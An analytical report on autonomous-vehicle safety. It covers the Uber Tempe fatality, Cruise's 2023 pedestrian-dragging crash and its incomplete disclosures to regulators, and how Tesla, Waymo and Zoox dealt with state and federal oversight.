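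The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect this and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

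Any one of several precautions would probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that a car using its own braking system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

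The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The operator had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. People become worse at monitoring an automated system as its failures become rarer. Researchers had documented this tendency, known as automation complacency, in aviation and shipping long before 2018, so Uber could have foreseen that a person alone in one of its cars would stop paying attention.

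### Had rivals followed Uber?

Uber cut to one operator per car about five months before the crash, which gave rivals time to do the same. The best evidence of what they did comes from the week of the crash, when reporters contacted all 52 companies then listed as holding California testing permits. Toyota, Nissan, and Ford with its partner Argo AI said they used two people per car, according to Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*. Only Waymo said it used one, and it had started doing so in 2015, two years before Uber. Waymo said it still used two when testing new hardware or software, or driving in new cities or on new types of road.

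It is harder to tell when Cruise began using two-person crews. General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) described two trained people in every test car, but the company issued that description in June 2018, after the crash, so it doesn't show how many people were in each car before then. TechRadar's *How GM Cruise trains the humans who operate its self-driving cars* listed Uber as the only company that did not use two people per car, which conflicts with what Waymo told Jalopnik.

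This evidence counts against the idea that Uber had started a general move to smaller crews. But reporters were asking about precautions days after a death, so a company that had recently copied Uber would have had good reason not to reply.

Rivals could also have responded by speeding up in other ways. In November 2017, weeks after Uber's change, Waymo announced that it was running cars in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars' performance is a simpler explanation than competitive pressure, although the timing would fit such pressure. Waymo had been developing the technology for eight years, and its cars had averaged 5,600 miles between interventions in California, compared with 1,250 for Cruise's. Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach 13, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018).

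At face value, those figures mean that an Uber car needed its operator about 430 times as often per mile as a Waymo car did. The true ratio could be very different, because the companies drove on different roads and may have counted different things. A cautious developer that tells its operators to take over early will also record more interventions. But even if the ratio was only a tenth as large, relying on one operator was much riskier in an Uber car than in a Waymo.

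Uber may have seen Waymo's smaller crews and concluded that one person was enough. If so, it copied a careful company's practice without the technology that made the practice reasonable. This is only a possibility, because Uber gave investigators a different reason, the tablet.

There is better evidence that Uber itself was under pressure. It aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, and local managers wanted to give its chief executive a "glitch-free ride" during a visit in April, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted in Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018). Company documents called the visit "Milestone 1: Confidence". Uber was losing a lot of money and spent heavily on drivers, so it would have had reason to hurry even without rivals. Still, its position resembles that of the runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which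 can overtake a stronger competitor only by being less safe. These accounts contain no evidence that the leading companies felt threatened enough to reduce their own safety in response.

### What Uber changed and what it lost

Uber stopped all testing on public roads immediately after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two people, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

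Uber also changed its software and organization. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and its own software no longer waited a second before braking. The software would now brake hard even if that could only soften an impact, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also set up an independent safety department, hired experienced people to run it, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Most of these measures needed only technology that was available in 2017.

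The crash also kept Uber from launching a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, as it had planned. Waymo opened one there that month, while Uber was still preparing to return to the road. Waymo's cars were already far ahead of Uber's, so the crash helped Waymo at most by removing a weak competitor.

In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, though Uber was short of cash and might have sold the unit even without the crash.

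### Which rivals paused

Four other companies stopped some or all of their testing in the days after the crash, for different reasons. Toyota suspended tests on public roads because the crash "may have an emotional effect on our test drivers", according to Quartz's *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*. Toyota kept testing on three closed courses, Smart Cities Dive reported. It may also have had a commercial reason to wait for the facts. It had been discussing a partnership with Uber and had not decided whether to buy Uber's software, according to Carrier Management.

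According to Edelstein's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*, Nvidia supplied chips for Uber's cars and wanted to learn more about the crash before resuming its own tests. The other two companies, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, stopped because the city of Boston asked them to. Within about two weeks, Boston was reportedly allowing nuTonomy to test again.

The Boston pause is the clearest case of shared reputation among these four, because officials there stopped two companies that had no part in the crash. Toyota and Nvidia both had dealings with Uber, and neither said it had lost confidence in its own technology. A Hyundai executive promised more caution, which is much weaker evidence than a change in practice.

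Ford continued testing and kept its 2021 target for launching commercial vehicles, and General Motors kept its 2019 target. Within two weeks of the crash, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 more cars and open its Phoenix service by the end of the year. These companies may have trusted their own precautions, or they may have felt unable to stop while the others kept going, and their announcements fit both explanations.

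In the years after the crash, progress "slowed markedly," according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to run robot cars in San Francisco without human backups* (2020), but that doesn't show that the crash caused the slowdown. By November 2018, Cruise was well behind schedule with technical problems still to solve, according to a Reuters story discussed in Robohub's *Waymo is first, but is Cruise second, and how can you tell?* (2018). Those problems would have delayed Cruise even without the crash.

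Waymo's experience in California supports the same conclusion. In October 2018 it became the first company to receive a permit to test there without a human driver in the car, Verdict reported. That was only seven months after the crash, so the state was still willing to grant permits to companies with better records. More than a year later, Waymo had still not begun those tests, so something other than the lack of a permit was holding it back.

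### How the states responded

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had attracted self-driving companies to the state by promising light regulation. In his letter suspending Uber, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to make public safety the top priority (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). The suspension did not apply to Waymo, Intel or Cruise, which also tested in the Phoenix area.

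Penalizing only the company at fault spares careful rivals, and in the two-firm race it deterred corner-cutting better than a rule that hurt everyone. But Arizona punished Uber for the accident, not for the conduct that had made it likely. The state did not require two operators, working emergency braking or a safety plan before or after the crash. A company that tested the same way but was lucky enough to avoid a crash would have faced no penalty. The threat of punishment after an accident does little to deter managers who believe, as Uber's presumably did, that their cars won't kill anyone.

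In October 2018 Ducey ordered the creation of a research institute whose work would include helping the state develop policy recommendations on automated vehicles. The NTSB considered this insufficient, and in November 2019 it recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application before testing, including a plan for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive operators, and that experts review each application.

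Pennsylvania went further. Its July 2018 guidance required developers that wanted to test above 25 mph to put a second person in the front of the car or show that a single operator had received enhanced training. Applicants also had to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. These conditions address what went wrong in Tempe, which supports the task force members' statement that the crash had influenced them. The state required all six applicants to supply more information before they got a permit.

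The guidance probably required little change from Uber's rivals. Companies that already put two people in each car could continue, while a company hoping to save money with smaller crews would have to justify them. Uber's slow loop in Pittsburgh fell below the speed threshold, so the state didn't ask for the second operator Uber used there.

As of June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on testing automated vehicles. The NTSB asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to tell all the states about the Tempe crash and encourage them to review developers' plans before allowing tests. The association's guidelines, published in May 2018, had not recommended such a review. They came out only two months after the crash, so most of the work on them was probably done before it.

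### The federal response

The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it cannot make rules. Its main request was for NHTSA, the federal regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. Under that requirement, Uber would have had to satisfy NHTSA that its plan for monitoring its operators was adequate.

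NHTSA had once considered a requirement of this kind. In its first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, it expected the assessments to be voluntary but said it might make them mandatory later. In its second policy, a year later, it kept them voluntary and said they would not need its approval. The third policy, released in October 2018, seven months after the crash, changed neither point, so developers could still decide whether to describe their safety practices and in how much detail.

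Few developers chose to submit an assessment. There were 16 assessments, compared with 62 California testing permits. The two groups don't match exactly, since some developers may have tested only in other states and some permit holders may have done little testing, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The assessments varied widely in detail. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, after the crash.

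In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond to its recommendations within 90 days. The assessments were still voluntary the following August, when Uber filed an expanded version and promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Nine months after the NTSB had called for a field-wide rule, the company at fault was disclosing more, but its competitors still didn't have to disclose anything. NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes in 2021, but the NTSB had wanted officials to examine precautions before a crash happened.

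Congress also considered a Senate bill, the AV START Act, that would have restricted the states' power to regulate the design of automated vehicles and allowed more exemptions from federal safety standards. It would also have required developers to send safety reports to the federal government. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

Opposition to the bill began before the crash. Days before Herzberg's death, Senator Edward Markey and four colleagues sent a letter urging a delay so that the Senate could study safety and privacy further, according to Smart Cities Dive. Afterwards, Markey said that strong rules should be in place before self-driving cars used the roads. The crash gave the bill's critics a powerful example and may have made them less willing to compromise, though the dates alone can't show that it changed any senator's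 position. If it did help to stop the bill, it perversely spared developers a reporting requirement much like the one the NTSB would ask for ten months later.

### Standards written by the industry

Guidance on supervising test drivers was already available to Uber. In March 2015, three years before the crash, SAE International published J3018, guidelines for testing automated vehicles on public roads. They covered how to train and oversee operators, choose routes, and move gradually to more complex surroundings. But they were voluntary and did not set performance criteria or test procedures. SAE revised them in 2019 and 2020.

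Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with SAE in April 2019, about a year after the crash. Its first best practice, published later that year, covered how companies should select, train and oversee safety operators. Uber had failed at exactly this, so the crash probably influenced the choice of topic. The topic alone doesn't prove it, however, because SAE had addressed similar issues in 2015 and more companies were putting test cars on the road each year.

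Among the founders, Ford and Toyota were already using two-person crews in the week of the crash, and General Motors described the same arrangement three months later. They had little to lose from a common standard for operators, since it could codify roughly what they already did. Such a standard could also protect them from the next careless competitor, but a voluntary standard binds only the companies that choose to follow it, and careless ones are the least likely to.

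The safety-testing organization UL published a broader standard, UL 4600, in April 2020. It developed the standard with Edge Case Research, a company that specializes in the safety of autonomous systems. UL 4600 describes how to build a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is safe enough. A developer following it has to analyse risks, evaluate its design process and show that the automated system works as intended. But the standard is mainly for finished vehicles that drive without human supervision. The NTSB reviewed it shortly before publication and did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing unfinished systems, so a car like the one in Tempe would have fallen largely outside its scope.

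## What did the suspension of Cruise do to the rest of the industry?

California's suspension of Cruise in October 2023 took Waymo's main robotaxi competitor off the road and did not visibly slow Waymo. The state later adopted rules for every robotaxi company, but it had begun work on the first of them before the crash that led to the suspension. Those rules grew out of complaints about driverless cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. Cruise's everyday disruptions probably did more than the crash to bring about rules for its rivals.

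### Cruise and Waymo before the crash

Cruise was expanding quickly. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that by October 2023 it had 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix, with early work under way in 11 more cities. It also planned to launch in Tokyo with Honda in 2026. General Motors had told investors that Cruise aimed to offer its service "as soon as possible", at a pace determined by safety, according to a later filing by Cruise (2024). In the summer of 2023, almost five years after opening its Phoenix service, Waymo still could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and Cruise could charge for them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (KTVU, *Calls mount for California to hit brakes on driverless vehicles*).

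The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers for money. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars.

The city had asked for a slower expansion. Between late May and December 2022, callers to 911 reported 92 occasions when a driverless car stopped where it shouldn't have, and the "large majority" involved Cruise, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request. Cruise's cars had also held up buses and trams, obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. By August 2023 the fire department had written 55 reports about driverless cars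 getting in its way, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023). Those reports covered the whole industry, so they don't show which company was worse.

San Francisco wanted the state to keep driverless services out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let fleets grow only in steps. The CPUC shared some of the city's concerns but replied that its rules set no standard for the cars' performance. It checked mainly that Cruise had a complete and reasonable plan for protecting passengers, and left the cars' technical safety to the DMV. Cruise and Waymo therefore got the same freedom on the same day. If either company had been holding back to avoid disrupting the city, it gained no advantage.

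Collision counts did not show which company drove more safely, because they did not account for miles driven. Between January and early October 2023, Cruise's cars were involved in 39 reported collisions and Waymo's in 46. Waymo's collision rate would be about 40% lower than Cruise's if it drove twice as many miles, but more than twice as high if it drove half as many. Even a rate per mile would leave out how serious each collision was and who caused it.

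San Francisco estimated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than the average human driver. The CPUC rejected the estimate because it was based on only six months and about 790,000 miles of driving, and because it compared driving in a dense city with a national average. Those objections are sound, but so little driving couldn't show that Cruise was safe either. The CPUC nevertheless described Cruise's safety record as good, noting that it had reported only five collisions under its driverless service permit, none with injuries. On the day California suspended Cruise, General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that Cruise's cars had far fewer collisions than human drivers.

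### The crash on 2 October

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the lane of an approaching, empty Cruise car and paused in the next lane. A Nissan driver hit her there without braking, threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the Cruise car's behaviour from its data. The Cruise car was travelling at about 18 mph when the Nissan hit the woman, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her too. Its software had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not predict that she might end up in the Cruise car's lane. She landed there about 0.8 seconds before the car reached her. The car began to brake and steer right about a quarter of a second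 before impact, and was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

The car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second before moving again. Its laser sensors had detected only her raised leg just before the impact, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, as required after a frontal impact, but the software treated the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not recognize this as an acceptable place to stop.

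The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It came to its final stop nearly nine seconds after hitting her, and only because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but would have noticed the impact and not driven on. The dragging was therefore a serious failure of Cruise's technology, but it is weaker evidence that Cruise accepted unusual risks in its driving. The car was designed to pull over after a minor collision to get out of traffic, and the city had been complaining about cars that stopped in traffic. The design became dangerous when the software failed to recognize that somebody was under the car. By 2 November, Cruise had developed an update that it said would have kept the car still, and it recalled 950 vehicles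 to install it. Exponent studied only this crash and did not assess Cruise's safety systems or culture as a whole, so its findings don't show that Cruise was careful, either.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The next day Cruise took a different kind of risk by not telling officials something they could later discover. The best account of that day comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

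More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the time the company began briefing government officials. An internal message mentioned it at 3:45 a.m., and notes from a meeting to prepare for the federal regulator, NHTSA, called it "the biggest issue". But Cruise had decided to play officials a 45-second video of the crash, let "the video speak for itself" and wait for questions.

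Officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise at 11:30 that morning. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the officials the whole video. Nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version the officials saw. It thought that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full one over a poor internet connection.

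That afternoon the video played without a problem for San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials. They noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, asked about the movement and had Cruise replay the footage several times. Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting were watching the full video for the first time, which supports Quinn Emanuel's view that the company was badly organized. The officials' questions also show that the dragging was easy to spot for anyone who saw the footage properly.

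Cruise also left the dragging out of its written accounts, which a bad connection can't explain. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, neither Cruise's 3 October report to the agency nor its 11 October follow-up mentioned the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. On 19 October Cruise told the CPUC in writing that the car had tried to pull over, again without mentioning the dragging. Cruise did send the full video to NHTSA on the first day and to the CPUC with its written answer. But it did not describe the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA until 3 November, ten days after California had suspended it.

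Some of this looks like negligence. Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for its crash reports, with little supervision from its lawyers. It later added missing details to four reports on other, minor crashes, which suggests that its reporting was routinely poor. But Cruise's leaders also had a strong motive to tell the story selectively. Early news reports had blamed their car for the first impact, and they were preoccupied with correcting those reports. Cruise gave reporters a video that stopped just before its own car hit the woman, and kept showing it into the afternoon of 3 October, hours after it had the full video. It was also waiting for the DMV to approve a larger operation in San Francisco, and alarming the agency could have put that approval at risk.

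Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence to establish that Cruise intended to mislead them, reasoning that the company was unlikely to have sent the video to one agency while trying to hide it from another. But it also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

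Quinn Emanuel's investigation had other limits. The firm interviewed no regulators, and its clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover General Motors' own. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). This makes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion look generous, though it doesn't prove what any one employee intended, since a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial.

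There is therefore better evidence that Cruise tolerated high risk in what it disclosed to officials than in how its cars drove. A company can do one without the other. Cruise might have driven as carefully as Waymo and still treated officials as opponents.

### Why California suspended Cruise

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service on 24 October. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety operator, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

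More candour might not have saved Cruise's permits, because the first reason for the suspension concerned the cars themselves, but it would probably have helped. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, and in a meeting during that time its officials accused Cruise of misleading them. A Highway Patrol official told Cruise that they felt they had been "punked". Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound.

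On the morning of the suspension, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the head of the DMV and asked, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" He was appealing to the companies' shared reputation, hoping the DMV would hesitate to harm the whole field. The DMV suspended Cruise within hours and left its competitors alone. Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city, including those in Texas and Arizona, where it could have tried to continue.

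To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and account for what it had left out when it described the crash. Other companies did not have to meet these conditions, even though their cars might also have failed to recognize a person underneath them. Arizona's suspension of Uber in 2018 had the same weakness, since it applied only to Uber. California's suspension was better in one respect, because it also punished Cruise for its incomplete account. Rivals can easily avoid that penalty by describing their crashes fully, even though they cannot guarantee that their cars will never injure anyone.

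### The fines and the end of Cruise

The fines came later and were small.

| Authority | Date | Fine | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Cruise sends it reports of collisions in California |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two years of extra reports and meetings, which NHTSA could extend by a year |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | Three-year agreement to defer prosecution, with a safety compliance program |

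In December 2023 the CPUC's *Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC to Show Cause* (2023) required Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized for giving officials incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. A judge asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days before it gave the CPUC the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, which was the most the CPUC could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission accepted the offer on 20 June 2024 (CPUC, *CPED Monthly Activity Report*, 2024). San Francisco's transport agency had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission relied on the one Cruise had paid for, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

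NHTSA's reporting requirements were more demanding than its fine. Every 90 days Cruise had to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, along with the safety benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding. It also had to say which results would require it to cut back. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had wanted federal officials to examine precautions of this kind at every developer, but NHTSA's order bound only Cruise.

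The fines totaled about $2.1 million, less than half a day's spending for Cruise, which had spent $1.4 billion in 2023 by late October. Its settlement with the injured woman, which SFist put at $8 million, was nearly four times as large. For a company of this size, losing permission to operate was a far greater deterrent than the fines.

Cruise cut 24% of its staff in December 2023 and replaced much of its senior leadership. A year later, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. The crash was probably not the only cause. Cruise was already losing huge sums, and General Motors would eventually have had to decide how long to keep paying. But the suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in its main market and gave Waymo time to pull ahead, which made continuing harder to justify.

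### Did Waymo pay for Cruise's failure?

Waymo kept driving after Cruise was suspended. Companies in California's robotaxi programs covered more than two million driverless miles in the three months to May 2024, continuing an upward trend, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise's driverless cars were off the road by then, so most of those miles must have been Waymo's.

State officials delayed Waymo's expansion only briefly. In February 2024, the CPUC's staff suspended Waymo's request to expand towards Silicon Valley and into Los Angeles so that they could review it further, but they approved it on 1 March, about six weeks after Waymo filed it. Cruise had waited almost eight months for the approval it received in August 2023, before the crash. The two requests raised different issues, but if the crash had seriously damaged the commission's trust in robotaxis generally,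 Waymo would probably have waited longer.

Waymo's gain is harder to estimate. The company lost its only large competitor in San Francisco just over two months after winning the right to charge for driverless rides there. Its paid driverless business in the city was starting from nothing, so it would have grown quickly even if Cruise had stayed.

There is some evidence that Cruise's failure also hurt its rivals' reputation. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney called on the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion of robotaxis in general (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). But the city had already asked the commission, soon after the August vote, to put both Cruise's and Waymo's new permits on hold, so the crash strengthened its argument against Waymo without changing its position.

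Claims Journal reported in June 2024 that Waymo and Zoox had also come under heavy scrutiny, which it attributed to crashes involving their own vehicles. Those crashes would have worried regulators whatever Cruise had done. An investor quoted by Hull and Welch said that companies in the field share one another's failures, but the same article described California's regulators as focused on Cruise. Even Honda, Cruise's partner in Tokyo, said the suspension had not changed its plans for now.

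On this evidence, California's penalty mostly affected Cruise and left Waymo free to expand. Waymo's service kept growing, but its rising mileage doesn't rule out some harm. Waymo might have grown even faster, or spent less time reassuring officials in new cities, if a Cruise car had never dragged a pedestrian.

### New rules for every company

In November 2024, the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) required companies in its robotaxi programs to report more about their operations. The commission had proposed new reporting in May 2023, more than four months before Cruise's crash, so the effort did not begin as a response to the crash or Cruise's lack of candour, although the timing makes it look like one. When the commission approved Cruise's expansion in August 2023, it said that any new requirements would apply to the permit as soon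 as it adopted them. It also acknowledged that its existing reports might not reveal emerging safety problems, and it wanted systematic data in place of the city's anecdotes about blocked streets and emergency crews.

The crash may have made the final rules stricter, but it did not start the process. Cruise's earlier behaviour probably helped to do that. Its cars made most of the unplanned stops that San Francisco counted in 2022, and the city used those stops to argue for more reporting. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis a month after the commission adopted the rules, but Waymo still had to comply with requirements that Cruise had helped bring about.

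A California law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, also applies to every company. Before the law, police had no simple way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The law also requires companies to let emergency crews speak to someone through the car, and to move their cars out of an area when officials order it. The DMV has since included the notices in its rewritten vehicle rules.

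Legislators passed the law within a year of the crash, and the publicity may have won it some votes. But its main provisions deal with traffic violations and blocked emergency scenes, which San Francisco's officials were already complaining about when Cruise and Waymo both had permits. Those provisions would not have stopped Cruise's car from dragging the woman, or made the company tell the DMV about it.

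## What happened when Tesla, Waymo and Zoox took different routes to driverless service?

Tesla has taken more legal risks than Waymo or Zoox, and by late 2026 it had faced few consequences. Federal rules were moving in the direction Tesla wanted, but the shift began before it put its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into service. There is no good evidence that Waymo or Zoox became less careful in response to Tesla. Waymo, widely regarded as the careful company, was also under federal investigation, partly because its cars drive far more miles than any other company's.

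### Tesla's customers as testers

Uber, Cruise and Waymo paid people to sit in their test cars, while Tesla tested much of its software in cars it had already sold. From 2020, Tesla let some owners use an unfinished "beta" version of Full Self-Driving on public roads. Legally this was driver assistance, so the owner remained responsible for the car.

Because owners supervised the software, Tesla could test it in far more cars, and on a wider variety of roads, than it could have staffed with employees, and the owners paid for the software. But Tesla had not hired or trained these people, and supervision was difficult enough that even one of Uber's trained operators had failed at it in Tempe. Automation complacency may have made Tesla's owners least attentive once the software seemed good enough to trust.

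According to InsideEVs, NHTSA told Tesla in 2021 that people were using the software on public roads, whatever Tesla called it. The agency was also concerned that Tesla was limiting what drivers could disclose about safety problems. That October, Tesla withdrew a new version less than a day after releasing it, when owners complained about false collision warnings and other faults. Tesla deserves credit for withdrawing it quickly, but testing by employees before release would probably have caught a fault that owners noticed within hours.

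Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, mostly to invited investors, analysts and influencers. Some of them posted videos of cars behaving erratically and possibly breaking traffic laws, and NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day, according to Fortune (2025). On 1 July the agency sent Tesla questions, including how many cars it was running. Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers confidential, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

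At first Tesla put an employee in the passenger seat to watch the road. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee in the car, while keeping one in the car for the rest. Tesla took this step only seven months after opening its service, while Waymo had taken it in 2017 after eight years of development. But Tesla had years of customers' driving to learn from, so the dates alone don't show that it moved too soon.

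### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report certain crashes of cars with driver assistance or automated driving systems. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and it originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes.

Tesla's crashes probably influenced what the order covered. NHTSA had spent years investigating crashes of Teslas that were using Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance system. In August 2021, about six weeks after issuing the order, it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. An order limited to robotaxis would not have covered any of these cars. But NHTSA also lacked a reliable way to learn about crashes of automated cars, so it might well have required reports from robotaxi companies even without Tesla's crashes.

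In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which 273 were Tesla's. These counts do not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because they also depend on how many cars use a system and how reliably its maker learns of crashes. Tesla had a large number of cars using its system, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Many other carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

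NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed, and they can leave out minor robotaxi crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The towing change probably helped Tesla most, since it had reported most of the driver-assistance crashes. The damage threshold was more useful to companies with large robotaxi fleets, such as Waymo.

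Tesla did not always meet the deadlines. In October 2025 NHTSA wrote that Tesla had filed "numerous" reports several months or more after the crashes, and that it was investigating whether the company had complied with the order (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). Late reports may come from poor record-keeping rather than concealment, as some of Cruise's omissions probably did, but a company that reports months late still looks safer in the meantime than a rival that reports on time. A field-wide reporting rule can put careful companies at a disadvantage if officials don't enforce it.

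### Zoox asked for permission and Tesla did not

Zoox and Tesla both built robotaxis that no human can drive. They faced the same legal question because federal standards require equipment that only a human driver would use. Under the brake standard, for example, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control."

Zoox originally took the same route as Tesla, certifying in July 2022 that its car met every federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the two disagreed for about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In December 2024 NHTSA reported that an inspection had found multiple apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

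In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its cars, the first given to American-built vehicles under the agency's newly expanded program. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the cars met all the standards, Just Auto reported. The exemption allowed Zoox to offer free rides, but it needed a second one to charge fares. NHTSA published the application for the second exemption in March 2026 and invited comments until 10 April. It granted the exemption on 30 July, four years after Zoox first declared its car legal.

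The second exemption covers standards on mirrors, brakes, lights, windscreen wipers, window glass and the protection of passengers. To grant it, NHTSA had to find that Zoox's car was at least as safe overall as one that met all these standards. But the agency did not judge how well the software drives. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), it said it had no authority to demand better driving as a condition of an exemption. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had provided no data to support its promises.

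Zoox also accepted limits. Its cap of 2,500 cars a year is well below the 10,000 a year that Amazon eventually hopes to build at a plant near Silicon Valley. NHTSA will keep supervising the service and, according to the law firm Baker Donelson, expects to update the operating conditions as Zoox's technology and operations change.

Tesla accepted none of these limits. It certified the Cybercab itself and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few cars. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A week later it sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost Tesla up to $139 million (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026).

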